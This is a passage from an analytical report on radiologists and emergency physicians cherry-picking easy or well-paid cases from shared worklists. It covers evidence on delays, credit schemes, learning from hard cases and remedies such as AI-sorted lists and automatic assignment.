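The hospitals gave each scan one of four priorities. "Hyperacute" scans came first because the patient's life was in danger. "Stat" scans, for acute but not life-threatening conditions, came second and made up almost two-thirds of the total. "Expedited" scans, such as those for patients waiting to go home, came third, and "routine" scans came last.

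Lagzi and colleagues compared each scan's expected pay with the work it involved. Low-priority scans that paid well for the work had significantly shorter turnaround times. This isn't necessarily cherry-picking, because if two routine scans are waiting and the platform has no rule for choosing between them, a radiologist who takes the better-paying one hasn't skipped a scan that should have come first.

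The second, more serious finding is that higher-priority scans took longer and were more likely to miss their deadlines when the pool held more well-paid, low-priority scans. Radiologists chose lower-priority scans that paid well for the work while higher-priority scans that paid less well waited. This fits both conditions for cherry-picking more closely than the earlier hospital studies do, because the hospitals had set an explicit order and the researchers measured what made a scan attractive.

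According to queueing theory, if radiologists always followed the priorities, a routine scan could delay an expedited one only if somebody was already reading it when the expedited scan arrived. The number of other routine scans in the pool, and what they paid, would make no difference, so this link suggests that radiologists don't always follow the priorities. Another explanation is that busy hours bring more scans of every kind and longer waits for all of them, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers allowed for total workload.

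The expedited class had the highest share of late scans, and Bernardo Quiroga, a co-author, said the delays "could be quite large". That high share is weak evidence of cherry-picking by itself, because expedited scans have to wait behind hyperacute and stat scans even when everyone follows the rules, and those two classes make up at least two-thirds of the work. The share of late scans also depends on how tight each class's deadline is.

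News coverage of the study made it sound more alarming than it was. Radiology Business opened by reporting that radiologists seemed to put lucrative scans ahead of more urgent ones, which might be causing "critical patient care delays". But Quiroga said the data didn't suggest that radiologists were neglecting medically urgent scans. The neglected scans had medium-level administrative or operational priority. Rotman School of Management's *Research Roundtable in Health Sector Improvement*, which summarises a talk by one of Quiroga's co-authors, lists the harms as blocked beds, dissatisfied patients and the resulting costs to hospitals.

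These published summaries give the direction of the effects but not their size, such as how many minutes a well-paid routine scan saved or how much more likely an expedited scan was to run late. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of picking happened and delayed other patients, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how much time it would gain by stopping the practice.

### Was it the money?

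The pattern fits a pay motive, but it would also fit a dislike of long scans, since being quick is part of what makes a scan pay well for the work. The radiologists in Ibanez and colleagues' study also favoured short cases, although they eventually had to read everything on their own lists.

A change in Medicare's credit for one type of scan would be a good test of whether radiologists pick scans for money or to avoid effort. If the RVUs for a knee MRI rose by a fifth and the work stayed the same, radiologists picking for money should start taking knee MRIs sooner, while those avoiding effort should carry on as before. An annual target offers another test, because a radiologist just short of a bonus in December has more to gain from quick credit than one who passed the target in October.

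There is still good reason to think that money matters more in a shared pool than when radiologists have their own lists. Suppose a radiologist's own list has a 12-minute expedited scan due in half an hour and ten routine scans of 3 minutes each, and every scan earns one credit. If the radiologist reads the expedited scan last instead of first, it is finished at minute 42 instead of minute 12, which makes it 12 minutes late. Either order earns 11 credits in 42 minutes, so reading the easy scans first earns nothing extra unless the shift ends before the list does.

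Now suppose two radiologists choose from the same queue of scans. While one spends 12 minutes on the expedited scan, the other reads four routine ones and earns four times as much. If more routine scans keep arriving, each radiologist earns more by leaving the expedited scan to the other, so it could wait a long time.

### Outside medicine

Evidence from other professions is much thinner, and the best-documented case involves corruption. The US Social Security Administration's rules required its hearing offices to assign disability appeals to judges in rotation. In Huntington, West Virginia, Judge David Daugherty took appeals brought by the lawyer Eric Conn out of the rotation and decided them himself. Staff of the Senate's homeland security committee described the arrangement in a 2013 report. Daugherty pleaded guilty in 2017 to accepting illegal payments from Conn, which totaled more than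 $609,000.

Conn paid Daugherty for favourable decisions, so the cases Daugherty took in breach of the queue's rule would have been worth taking even if they had been long and difficult. A radiologist who picks short scans, by contrast, is responding to the employer's own pay scheme. Better credit might change the radiologist's choices, but it would not have stopped the bribes. The Huntington case does show that a rotation rule gives little protection if a worker can reassign cases without anyone stepping in.

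Staff who decide US veterans' benefit claims have targets for how much work they complete. Before the Department of Veterans Affairs began distributing claims nationally in 2016, each regional office mostly handled its own claims. A target that gave too little credit for thick files would tempt staff to take thin ones, but this is only a prediction from the incentives.

The evidence for IT help desks is mostly anecdotal. Managers complain that technicians close password resets and leave the network faults, which is plausible where the desk counts closed tickets. Volunteers who check new articles or edits for websites such as Wikipedia can also skip items, but they are unpaid, so pay can't explain any backlog of hard submissions there.

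### Giving credit in minutes

Elizabeth Bergey blames relative value units (RVUs) for cherry-picking because they don't distinguish easy cases from complex ones. Her practice gives readers credit in minutes. Health Imaging reports that its software bases the credit on details such as the patient's age and the type of scan, so a scan of a 69-year-old with several illnesses would earn the reader more than a routine follow-up of a 30-year-old.

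Bergey says job satisfaction has risen and the practice has kept turnaround times under control with fewer staff. But the same software also sends scans to particular radiologists, so these improvements may have little to do with the credit. The evidence is also one leader's account of her own practice.

Reviewers paid by the minute can be paid for the time a scan actually took or the time it was predicted to take. Paying for actual minutes removes the reason to pick short scans, but also the reward for working quickly. Paying for predicted minutes keeps that reward, but how well it works depends on how good the predictions are.

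Basing credit on the average time for each type of scan would still reward radiologists for choosing easy cases. Sexauer and Bestler (2022), in *Time Is Money*, analysed more than 100,000 examinations at a Swiss hospital and found that radiologists took an average of 16 minutes to report a head or chest CT and 18 for an abdominal CT. Credit based on those averages would be almost the same for all three, and an easy chest CT would earn as much as a hard one.

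The patient's condition also affects how long a scan takes to read. *The Composite Severity Score for Lumbar Spine MRI* found that lower-back scans took longer to read and report when the spine had more degenerative disease. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of CT scans of the bowel, notes that a scan showing polyps or cancer takes longer than a clear one. In both cases, the scan is slow to read because of something the radiologist finds while reading it.

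If the department sets the credit before the reading, a radiologist who finds a polyp gets no credit for the extra work. Raising the credit afterwards to reflect what the report describes would solve this, but it would also give radiologists a reason to describe more disease. Most would presumably resist, but the case for changing the credit rests mostly on the idea that radiologists respond to credit.

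### What the clock misses

Hospital computers record when radiologists open and sign reports, but these records need a good deal of interpretation before they could replace the surveys. The bowel-scan study measured the time from the signing of one report to the signing of the next. If a radiologist signed a chest X-ray at 9:00 and a bowel scan at 9:30, the researchers assumed that the bowel scan had taken 30 minutes. That would include any phone call in between, or ten minutes spent searching the list for something easy. A credit scheme based on such records could pay radiologists for the time they spend looking for easy cases.

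The lower-back study instead timed each report from its opening to its completion. This excludes the search but includes interruptions, so the researchers dropped the 3,058 scans, about 7 percent of the archive, that appeared to take more than an hour. Most were probably interrupted, but the cutoff also removed any that really took that long. Those are the scans that colleagues most want to avoid, and a prediction based on the remaining data would give too little credit for them.

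Asking radiologists to estimate reading times avoids the interruptions but has the same weakness as the Medicare surveys. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, which is based on such estimates, also says that tasks other than reading scans, and switching between tasks, can take up half of a radiologist's working time. A scheme that credits only reading minutes would penalise radiologists who take on other work, such as answering the phone.

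Timing work would be even harder in emergency departments, because physicians look after several patients at once. Skopec and Berenson report that electronic records give reliable times for procedures, but not for the many outpatient services during which clinicians multitask without pausing the timer.

### Would better credit end the picking?

Suppose a department credits every lower-back MRI with 10 minutes, but a mild case takes 6 and a severe one takes 20. The mild case earns 1.67 credited minutes per minute of work and the severe one earns 0.5. If better software predicts 7 minutes for the mild case and 17 for the severe one, and the department credits those times instead, the rates become 1.17 and 0.85. The mild case then earns about 1.4 times as much credit per minute as the severe one, down from 3.3 times.

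The amount of picking that remains then depends on what radiologists can see that the software doesn't use. Bergey describes colleagues who hover over a case, notice that the referring doctor is a cancer specialist and leave it alone. They gain nothing financially by noticing this if the software's prediction already accounts for it. Otherwise, they can still pick out cases that pay well for the work involved, even if the prediction is right on average.

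A radiologist's own speed also affects which scans are worth more to them. Suppose the average radiologist needs 10 minutes for either a brain scan or a knee scan, while a brain specialist needs 7 for the brain and 14 for the knee. The specialist earns twice as much per minute from brains as from knees, and will prefer them. That might be good for everyone, as long as somebody else is quick at knees. Setting the credit by each radiologist's own speed would remove the preference, but a slow reader would then get more credit than a fast one for the same scan.

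Some minutes of work are also harder than others, as Skopec and Berenson show by comparing a minute of brain surgery with a minute spent interpreting an ultrasound. The half-hour CT in the opening scene is more tiring than ten normal ones and carries more legal risk, so a radiologist who earned the same per minute from both would still have reasons to prefer the normal ones. The department would have to pay more per minute for the hard scan to make it equally attractive, and someone would have to decide how much more.

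People also pick easy cases when they gain no money by it, as Chang and Obermeyer's emergency physicians and Kagan's participants did. Better credit should reduce picking where pay is part of the cause, but none of these studies shows how large that part is. Better credit would also be fairer to the colleagues who end up with the half-hour scans, even if no one's choices changed.

Quiroga thinks badly calculated RVUs are the likely root of the delays, but considers them too costly to realign and suggests changing which scans radiologists can see. Realigning the RVUs would not put expedited scans first. Even perfect credit per minute would only make an expedited scan pay as well as a routine one, so radiologists would no longer lose money by following the hospital's priorities but would still have no financial reason to do so.

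## Whether skipping hard cases slows learning

A radiologist who always leaves the half-hour scans to colleagues gets less practice at reading them. KC and colleagues argue that doctors who keep picking easy cases improve less as a result. In their account, doctors improve with practice partly by learning a routine but largely by learning the intricacies of the work, which they learn mostly from hard cases.

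In the published version of their emergency department study, KC and colleagues found that taking easier patients rather than harder ones was associated with less improvement in service times. This supports the idea that skipping hard cases slows learning, but the association could have other explanations. Hard patients stay longer, so their stays have more room to shrink. Doctors who are improving quickly may also feel ready for harder patients, in which case their learning would influence which patients they choose.

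### Practice and starting skill

Doctors improve with practice, though not always by much. Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2016) found that new obstetricians' rates of maternal complications fell steadily as they gained experience. In one of Ibanez and colleagues' models, each additional thousand readings made a qualified radiologist only about 0.2 percent faster.

The obstetricians' first-year skill explained more of the later differences in their performance than experience did. Easy pickers and their colleagues may also have differed from the start, which is another reason not to treat the working paper's 5.6 percent gap between them as a sign of slower learning.

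### What trainees learned in San Francisco

The most detailed evidence on learning from hard cases comes from trainee emergency physicians at the University of California, San Francisco. Chu (2024), in *Task Allocation and Training in Nonprofit Emergency Departments*, used two years of hospital records to study how trainees changed over a four-year programme. Chu called patients complex if the information known on arrival predicted they would need to be admitted, and simple if it predicted they could go home.

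Complex patients' stays fell by about 9.4 percent over the four years, after adjustment for differences between patients, while simple patients' stays didn't change. Chu concludes that trainees arrive mostly able to treat simple patients and spend the programme learning to treat complex ones.

The contrast is less certain than those two results suggest. In the simplest comparison, complex stays shortened by 2.3 percent a year and simple stays lengthened by 0.4 percent, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point, so chance could just about explain the difference. The difference is clearer in a second model, which follows each trainee's own progress. In that model, each doubling of a trainee's time in the programme shortened complex stays by about 3 percent and left simple stays unchanged.

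Trainees also learned things that a patient's length of stay doesn't measure. They treated about three patients per shift when they started and almost eight by the end, and most of the extra patients were simple. They did this mainly by looking after about three patients at once instead of one and a half. If a trainee looks after twice as many patients and the simple ones still leave as soon as before, the trainee has presumably become better at handling simple cases. Trainees also became quicker at ordering the first test or treatment. Each doubling of time in the programme cut the delay before that first order by about 8 percent for complex patients and 6 percent for simple ones.

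A larger gap in the argument is that Chu shows trainees got faster with complex patients, but not that treating complex patients made them faster. Trainees saw both simple and complex patients throughout, so their experience with each grew together. Chu assumes that treating simple patients teaches nothing about treating complex ones. That seems too strong, since even a patient with a sprained ankle gives a trainee practice at taking a history.

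### How many hard cases does a picker miss?

Doctors in the same department can end up with different experience. A study listed in WestJEM (2025), an emergency medicine journal, reports substantial variation in the medical complaints that trainees in a single programme see. Cherry-picking could cause this, but so could the schedule or luck.

In San Francisco, trainees chose their patients with guidance from senior physicians, and they didn't avoid complex ones overall. Of the patients seen by either emergency trainees or senior physicians, trainees treated 77 percent of the complex ones and 58 percent of the simple ones. But first-year trainees were 15 percent less likely to get a complex patient when the waiting room was fairly full (the 75th percentile) than when it was fairly quiet (the 25th). Chu interprets this as a sign that supervisors teach less when teaching would delay more people.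 Trainees lose practice at hard cases whether they or their supervisors make the choice.

For qualified doctors, the change in case mix looks small. According to Fast Company, a business magazine, KC and colleagues found that each extra patient in a doctor's care made the doctor 8 percent more likely to pick an easy case. If 18 percent of a doctor's patients are normally easy, always having three more patients than a colleague would raise that share to about 23 percent and lower the share of hard patients from 82 percent to about 77 percent.

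Chu's learning curve gives a rough idea of what that would do to speed, if we assume that only complex patients teach anything and that halving their number has the same effect as halving the time in training:

| Hard patients seen, compared with a colleague | Extra time per hard patient |
|---|---|
| 6 percent fewer | 0.3 percent |
| 25 percent fewer | 1.4 percent |
| 50 percent fewer | 3.3 percent |
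| 69 percent fewer | 5.6 percent |

On these assumptions, doctors who pick easy cases would have to see less than a third as many hard patients as their colleagues to end up 5.6 percent slower. Nothing in the emergency department studies suggests that picking changes the mix that much. The calculation applies a learning curve from trainees at one hospital to qualified doctors at another, so its figures are rough. But unless the true curve is far steeper, slower learning can explain only a small part of the 5.6 percent gap.

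### What the practice costs

Training also slows the department down in the short term, because new trainees are slower than experienced ones. Chu estimates that the hospital has to accept 1 percent longer complex stays now to make a trainee 0.047 percent faster later. For an average complex stay of 6.6 hours, that means about 4 extra minutes now to save 11 seconds later.

The 11 seconds recur with every complex patient the trainee treats afterwards, possibly for 30 years, so the trade is better than it first looks. Chu simulated a hospital that trained its doctors less in order to see 2 percent more patients. In the simulation, the eventual loss to those doctors' careers and their future patients was 17 times the hospital's gain.

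The multiple is different in Chu's dissertation, *Essays in Hospital Organization, Infrastructure, and Productivity* (2024), completed a few months later, which puts the cost of reduced training at just over four times the hospital's savings. The underlying estimates of learning changed little. The fall in complex stays rose from 9.4 to 10.3 percent, and the gain from a 1 percent delay rose from 0.047 to 0.053 percent. The finding that training pays off in the long run is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much it pays off.

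Letting trainees skip hard patients may therefore be a reasonable way for a busy department to get through an afternoon, but it may leave those trainees less skilled over the next 30 years. The hospital has little reason to correct this on its own, since many of the patients who would benefit from better-trained doctors will be treated elsewhere.

### Radiologists who changed the order

Evidence from radiologists who reordered their own lists seems at first to contradict this. Ibanez and colleagues checked whether a habit of reading cases out of turn slowed doctors down in the long run. They added the share of each radiologist's past readings done out of turn to their model of reading time, and its coefficient was 0.0000. Taken literally, this means a radiologist who had always read out of turn would now read as fast as an otherwise similar one who never had, to within a hundredth of a percent.

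That result is implausibly precise. The standard error is also 0.0000, whereas a similar measure, the share of shortest cases read so far in a shift, has a standard error of 0.0145 in the same data. The variable may be a running count of deviations rather than a share, which could explain the zeros. In that case, a coefficient of 0.00001 per deviation would still print as zero but would add 5 percent to reading times after 5,000 deviations. In the version that counts only earlier shifts, past deviations are associated with slower reading, and the coefficient is statistically significant. The researchers may be right to conclude that past deviations have no effect, but the table doesn't rule out a modest one.

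Even if the true effect is zero, that wouldn't be evidence against the learning argument. These radiologists worked from their own lists, so they still got practice from any case they put off, whereas emergency physicians can leave a hard patient to a colleague. The two results are consistent if missing hard cases slows learning but postponing them doesn't.

Experience may also matter, because people learn most at the beginning. If Chu's curve continued after the programme, a doctor who had finished four years of training would need another four years to shorten complex stays by a further 3 percent. Qualified radiologists may have had little left to learn, whatever order they read cases in. But this can't be the whole explanation, since KC and colleagues also studied qualified specialists and found a difference in learning.

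The order of cases could still affect learning in ways that reading speed doesn't show. *Pilot Evaluation of an Online Resource for Learning Paediatric Chest Radiograph Interpretation* describes a course whose designers mixed abnormal X-rays randomly into each practice set, because earlier research had found that people improve more with mixed cases than with similar cases grouped together. If this holds on the job, radiologists who save all their knee scans for one sitting may learn less from them, even though they read every one.

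### Faster is not the same as better

Apart from the obstetricians' complication rates, the measures of learning at work so far have mostly been about speed. A doctor could get faster by becoming more skilled or less thorough, and one who learned to spot a rare condition might get slower.

Chu measured quality by the share of discharged patients who came back within 14 days, which didn't fall as trainees gained experience. Trainees could have become better at diagnosis without lowering that share, because a senior physician also examined each patient and agreed the plan of care, and would have caught many of a beginner's mistakes before the patient went home. With experience, trainees placed more of the orders themselves, especially for complex patients, which suggests that they needed less help. When unsupervised doctors skip hard cases, the effect on their accuracy could be larger than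 any in Chu's data, because no senior physician checks their work.

### Normal cases teach something too

If hard cases teach the most, a diet of nothing but hard cases ought to be ideal. Radiologists have good reasons to doubt this.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider what would happen if software in the UK reported normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. They argue that regularly seeing normal X-rays helps radiologists stay confident about calling one normal. Without that exposure, a radiologist's threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal might drift. They also expect a list full of complex cases to be more tiring and lead to more errors. Trainees could lose the most, because some radiologists consider it harder to be sure an image is normal than to find disease.

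Nash and colleagues don't measure any of these effects, but research on how radiologists work makes the first one plausible. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* describes evidence that experts notice where an image departs from their mental picture of a normal one, rather than scanning it systematically, and that they need to see plenty of normal images to form that picture. In *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, one radiologist complains that formal training doesn't usually teach people to read normal cases, though fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer.

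The best mix for learning is probably between the two extremes. The paediatric X-ray course cites earlier studies in which training sets worked best when 50 to 70 percent of the images were abnormal, a far higher share than a screening radiologist sees.

Software might not remove all the normal cases. Nash and colleagues cite systems that catch over 99 percent of abnormal X-rays but recognise only 28 to 67 percent of normal ones. If a list has 60 normal X-rays and 40 abnormal ones, and the software correctly removes half of the normal ones, the radiologist still reads 30 normal X-rays, and the abnormal share rises from 40 percent to 57 percent. The remaining normal images would probably be the less obvious ones, though, so the radiologist's idea of normal could still shift.

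A reviewer who cherry-picks mostly normal scans from a shared pool can lose practice at difficult ones, while the colleague left with the rest can see so much disease that it begins to look ordinary. Nash and colleagues suggest keeping lists mixed or allocating some normal X-rays at random, which would help both.

Which hard cases are useful also depends on who is reviewing them. In *Trainee selection of tasks in postgraduate medical education*, Blissett, Mensour and colleagues start from the idea that trainees learn best from tasks slightly beyond their current ability, and ask whether cherry-picking could help them find those tasks. A first-year trainee who skips a patient with five interacting illnesses may learn more from a straightforward case of pneumonia. But a tired trainee choosing from a busy waiting room may pick patients for reasons other than learning.

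### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether hard cases build skill, a hospital would need to assign the mix of cases at random. Software could give one group of trainee radiologists 20 percent hard scans for six months and another group 50 percent, with everyone working the same hours. Each trainee would then work alone through the same set of easy, hard and normal old scans. The researchers would record reading times, missed findings and false alarms, and compare them with the trainee's results on a similar test taken before the six months began.

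The experiment should compare radiologists who skip hard scans with those who don't over equal hours, not equal numbers of scans. A radiologist who skips one half-hour scan can read ten short ones instead, and the experiment should count whatever the radiologist learns from them.

The researchers would also need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how long the trainee took. They could use the method from the paediatric X-ray course, in which twelve trainees and medical students scored each image on features such as how subtle and how typical it was.

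A third group could choose their own scans, and each trainee in a fourth group could receive the same mix as one of the choosers. If the choosers did better than the trainees matched with them, they would presumably be picking cases that suited their level, as Blissett and colleagues suggest they might. If the two groups did equally well but worse than trainees with more hard scans, the mix would explain the gap.

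Ordinary hospital records are a poor substitute. The radiology company already assigned scans at random, but over thousands of scans, radiologists end up with nearly the same share of hard ones. If 20 percent of all scans are hard, the share will be between 19 and 21 percent for nearly every radiologist who reads 5,000. Patients' stays also vary too much in length to reveal a small difference in skill. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 1.4 percent slowdown in the earlier table, researchers would need about 11,000 complex patients in each group, even if the trainees were otherwise identical. Chu's estimates of how trainees' speed with complex patients changed use about 8,900 stays in total.

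Testing everyone on the same scans removes most of that variation. Such a test would also be easier to run in radiology than in an emergency department, because a hospital can reuse old scans with known outcomes, and no patient has to wait while a trainee practises.

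## What happens when choice is narrowed or removed

A radiology department can get its half-hour scans read on time without abolishing choice. It can show everyone which scans each reader takes, re-sort the list, hide part of it, offer each reader a few scans, or hand scans out one at a time. Each option leaves readers less freedom than the one before.

### Showing who picks what

The mildest remedy is to leave the list unchanged and let colleagues see each other's choices. A radiologist who skips six chest CTs in a morning might feel awkward if the others could see.

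The closest evidence comes from the emergency department that Chan studied, where a screen showed how many patients each physician was treating. When the triage nurse assigned patients, physicians still stalled to avoid new ones, and stays were 0.6 percent longer for each extra patient who had arrived in the previous hour. The screen may have encouraged stalling, since a high count made a physician look busy.

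Having a colleague nearby made much more difference. The department had two areas, called pods, and usually two physicians worked in each. When a physician was alone in a nurse-assigned pod while others worked elsewhere in the department, each new arrival lengthened patients' stays about five times as much as when a colleague shared the pod. Physicians who were alone in the whole department didn't stall, because they had nobody to pass work to. Chan's explanation is that a colleague in the same pod can see whether someone is really busy, for example by how often staff go into a patient's room.

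A display meant to discourage cherry-picking should therefore show more than totals. It could list the scans that each radiologist opened and then left, which would help identify those who look at hard cases and skip them. It would still miss those who avoid a hard case by looking busy until someone else takes it.

Who the colleagues are also matters. Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Lucchese (2026) compared permanent and contracted doctors in the emergency department of a large public hospital. The permanent doctors worked more unpaid overtime to discharge their patients promptly, but only when this helped other permanent doctors. Remote radiologists who have never met may not care much what the others think of the cases they pick.

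### Re-sorting the list

Software can put a list in a better order and still let people choose from it. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, tested an AI-ordered list with eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital. The radiologists first read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays again, with software that put the most urgent first and helped to draft the reports. The median time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 676 minutes to 56.

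The new order can't explain most of that. Sorting moves some X-rays forward by moving others back, yet the normal X-rays, which the software ranked last, were also finished 90 percent sooner. The drafted reports explain part of the improvement, since the median time spent on each X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Radiologists also worked from a live list in the first session and a saved set in the second, so in the first session the clock could be running before the hospital had taken the X-ray.

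Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the order and the drafted reports. Comparing X-rays within the second session, when radiologists had drafted reports for all of them, gives a rough estimate of the order's effect. The median was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 for normal ones. If the order had made no difference, both would have been near the overall median of 56, so sorting seems to have brought critical X-rays forward by about 37 minutes and put normal ones back by about 8. Only 28 X-rays were critical, so these figures are imprecise. The 442 that the software marked as urgent, the next level down, moved forward by only about 3 minutes, perhaps because they made up 42 percent of the list.

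Other hospitals have used AI to change the order in which scans are read, without having it draft reports. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-month trial in which software upgraded routine head CTs to "stat" if it detected bleeding. A review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, reports that the median time to detect bleeding fell from 512 minutes to 19 in one real-world deployment.

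Gains that large are possible only when a scan would otherwise have waited for hours. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, found no significant difference in how soon radiologists opened flagged and unflagged head CTs from the emergency department, probably because they read emergency scans quickly anyway.

Moving a scan up the list also seems to reduce turnaround times more than sending a notification about it. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a systematic review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for software that only sent notifications. Different studies tested the two kinds of software, so differences between hospitals may have contributed to the gap.

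### Raising an item's priority as it waits

Letting AI order the list creates a new risk that some scans will wait too long. If the software wrongly ranks a scan as normal, new arrivals can keep going ahead of it. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays using data from a Hamburg hospital. Their software missed 18 percent of cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They then added a rule that moved any X-ray to the top of the list once it had waited for a set maximum time. The table shows turnaround times in minutes.

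| Order of the list | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal, average | Normal, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in, first-out | 80 | 890 | 80 | 940 |
| AI order | 36 | 1,178 | 114 | 2,093 |
| AI order with a maximum wait | 39 | 979 | 114 | 1,412 |

The rule added 3 minutes to the average time for pneumothorax but cut the longest time by more than three hours. When Baltruschat and colleagues made the software more cautious, so that it missed only 5 percent of pneumothorax cases, it wrongly flagged 20 percent of the other X-rays, and the longest time for a pneumothorax rose to 1,293 minutes. The few cases it still missed probably waited behind the false alarms.

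The simulated radiologist always took the top scan on the list. A real radiologist can skip that scan if they dislike it, as Bergey's "stopper cases" show. Law and colleagues describe an earlier system, designed by Halsted and Froehle, that ranked scans partly by how long they had waited but let radiologists choose freely. Turnaround times didn't change. The number of scans had risen, so the ranking may have kept turnaround times from getting worse, but this is weak support for an ageing rule that people can ignore.

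### Hiding the attractive scans

A platform can hide the scans that radiologists prefer, rather than move a neglected scan up the queue. In West Virginia University's account of the study of remote radiologists, co-author Quiroga suggests hiding some well-paid routine scans that aren't due soon when expedited scans are about to miss their deadlines.

Suppose an expedited scan that takes 12 minutes to read is due in 20 minutes, and the pool also contains ten routine scans that take 3 minutes each and aren't due until tomorrow. The platform could hide the routine scans until somebody opened the expedited scan. The delay would do very little harm, because there is plenty of time left to read the routine scans.

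Quiroga expects the change to cost almost nothing and to be invisible to radiologists, which may be optimistic. Radiologists paid per scan would have good reason to notice that the easy work kept disappearing, and could log off until it came back. Similar attempts to hide information from ride-hailing drivers were not fully effective. Castro, Ma and colleagues (2021) report in *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms* that experienced drivers phoned their passengers to ask where they were going. A platform might do better to announce the rule and to hide routine scans only from radiologists qualified to read the expedited one.

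A more common exposure rule shows each scan to more people as its deadline approaches. In the version *LBA* describes, only specialists see a scan for the first third of the time allowed. A wider group sees it for the second third, and then everybody does. In a simulation with ten readers and 60 scans, readers finished 74 percent of scans on time under this rule, compared with 64 percent when everyone saw everything. But 11 percent of scans were more than 45 minutes late, up from 7 percent, possibly because showing a scan to more people doesn't make any of them want to read it.

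### Offering a short list

*LBA* proposes software that chooses a few scans for each reader, who can then take them in any order. The paper scores the software's performance with a penalty that rises steeply with lateness. A scan finished exactly on its deadline adds 1 point, one finished an hour late adds about 7, and one finished two hours late adds about 55.

In the simulations, the average penalty was 59 when each reader saw two scans, 65 with five, 69 with ten and 79.5 with fifteen, compared with 78 when every reader saw all the scans. Limiting readers to two scans cut the penalty by about a quarter, but limiting them to fifteen did not reduce it.

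The simulated readers preferred certain types of scan, based on records of what real radiologists had chosen, but they couldn't tell an easy chest CT from a hard one, as a real reader often can. Whether a short list stops readers from picking the easy scans within a type depends on what happens to the scans they skip. If skipped scans stay on a list that holds two, a reader who skips one hard scan has only one place left for an easy one, and has to take a hard scan if another fills that place. If the software keeps replacing skipped scans, the reader can wait for an easier one.

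### Assigning scans automatically

The best-documented automatic system is at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre where many patients have a CT scan in the morning and see their doctor in the afternoon. Radiologists used to pick scans from a few large lists, and office staff phoned or emailed when they needed a report urgently. Software now assigns scans by the patients' next appointments, then the rest from oldest to newest, and emails radiologists about upcoming appointments.

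Law and colleagues compared the year before the first wave of COVID-19 with the year after it, using 232,022 CT examinations. Urgent requests for reports fell from 25 a day to 10. The average turnaround time fell from 337 to 251 minutes for patients with same-day appointments, and from 914 to 474 minutes for patients with no immediate appointment.

The number of radiologists available each day also rose 8 percent. Law and colleagues say the number of scans rose 9 percent, which would roughly cancel this out, but their own counts show a rise of only 4 percent, from 113,676 to 118,346. Each radiologist therefore had about 4 percent fewer scans to read. In a busy department, that could shorten waits considerably.

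Reordering alone could hardly have shortened the wait for patients both with and without appointments. The software puts those without an appointment last, yet turnaround times for their scans improved the most. Fewer interruptions would have helped only a little, since Law and colleagues estimate the saving at up to 90 minutes a day, or about 3 minutes per radiologist. The extra staff probably mattered more, and the end of searching and skipping may also have helped, but the study didn't measure either effect.

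Other parts of the hospital were improving too. In one surgical clinic, the median wait fell from 33 minutes to 21 for patients who had a CT the same day, and from 27 to 18 for similar patients who didn't. The new system is unlikely to have caused the improvement for patients who didn't have a CT.

The fall in urgent requests is more convincing. Staff made those requests because appointments were approaching, and the software now took these into account. But the requests measure how often staff interrupted radiologists, not how often radiologists avoided hard scans.

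Texas Children's Hospital, the academic department mentioned earlier where hourly output became more even, explicitly aimed to curb cherry-picking. McKee (2021) reports in *Automated Assignment Tool May Make Radiologists’ Workloads More Equitable* that software there assigned non-urgent CT and MRI scans to neuroradiologists every three minutes during weekday working hours. Urgent "stat" scans stayed in a shared pool so that anyone with time could take them.

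Average turnaround for stat scans, which were left in the pool, fell from 83 minutes to 59, while turnaround for assigned scans barely changed, from 142 minutes to 144. The average across all scans was 131 minutes before the change and 129 after it, so the department seems to have shifted waiting away from urgent patients without getting much more done.

This gives some support to Quiroga's proposal. Once the software had taken the routine scans out of the pool, radiologists choosing a scan could find only urgent ones. However, the comparison covers just three months in 2020 and three in 2021, and the pandemic began during the first period.

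### When colleagues divide the work themselves

Chan's study offers the best evidence for leaving people some choice. Until March 2010, the nurse assigned patients to individual physicians in one of the two pods. After that, the nurse assigned patients only to the pod, and its two physicians decided who would treat each one. The other pod had always worked this way. Most physicians worked in both pods, and their pay didn't change.

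Chan found that patients' stays were 11 to 15 percent shorter, or about 20 to 25 minutes, when physicians divided the patients among themselves. Costs, admissions, return visits and deaths did not change significantly, though the estimates for return visits and deaths were imprecise.

Almost all of the gain came because physicians stopped stalling. When they shared the patients, stays no longer lengthened as more people arrived. A physician can't avoid a new patient by holding on to an old one if a colleague in the same pod can see that the old one is ready to leave. Chan also found signs that colleagues punished stalling in the first few months, when a physician who already had more patients became more likely to get the next one. *Teamwork and Moral Hazard* (Chan, 2016), the published version, reaches the same conclusion about why sharing worked.

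Physicians don't seem to have held off on new patients and left them to their colleague, since patients did not wait longer for a physician's first order.

In May 2011, the hospital put both pods under nurse assignment, found that this made them less efficient, and reversed the change in January 2012. Chan doesn't use data from this period because a third pod opened at the same time.

These results seem to conflict with the Californian study by Song and colleagues, in which stays became shorter after the department began assigning patients at triage. The results may differ because physicians had less to gain from being slow in California, where stalling only delayed their own patients. In Chan's nurse-assigned pod, the next patient had not yet been assigned, so a slow physician could hope that the nurse would choose somebody else.

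Chan's study therefore shows the risk of assigning work by a measure that workers can inflate. Software that sends each new scan to the radiologist with the fewest open cases would have the same weakness, because a radiologist could look busy by leaving finished reports unsigned. The study is weaker support for large shared pools, because it involved pairs of physicians working in the same place, and a remote radiologist can't see whether a colleague in another city is really busy.

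### What workers know, and what they want

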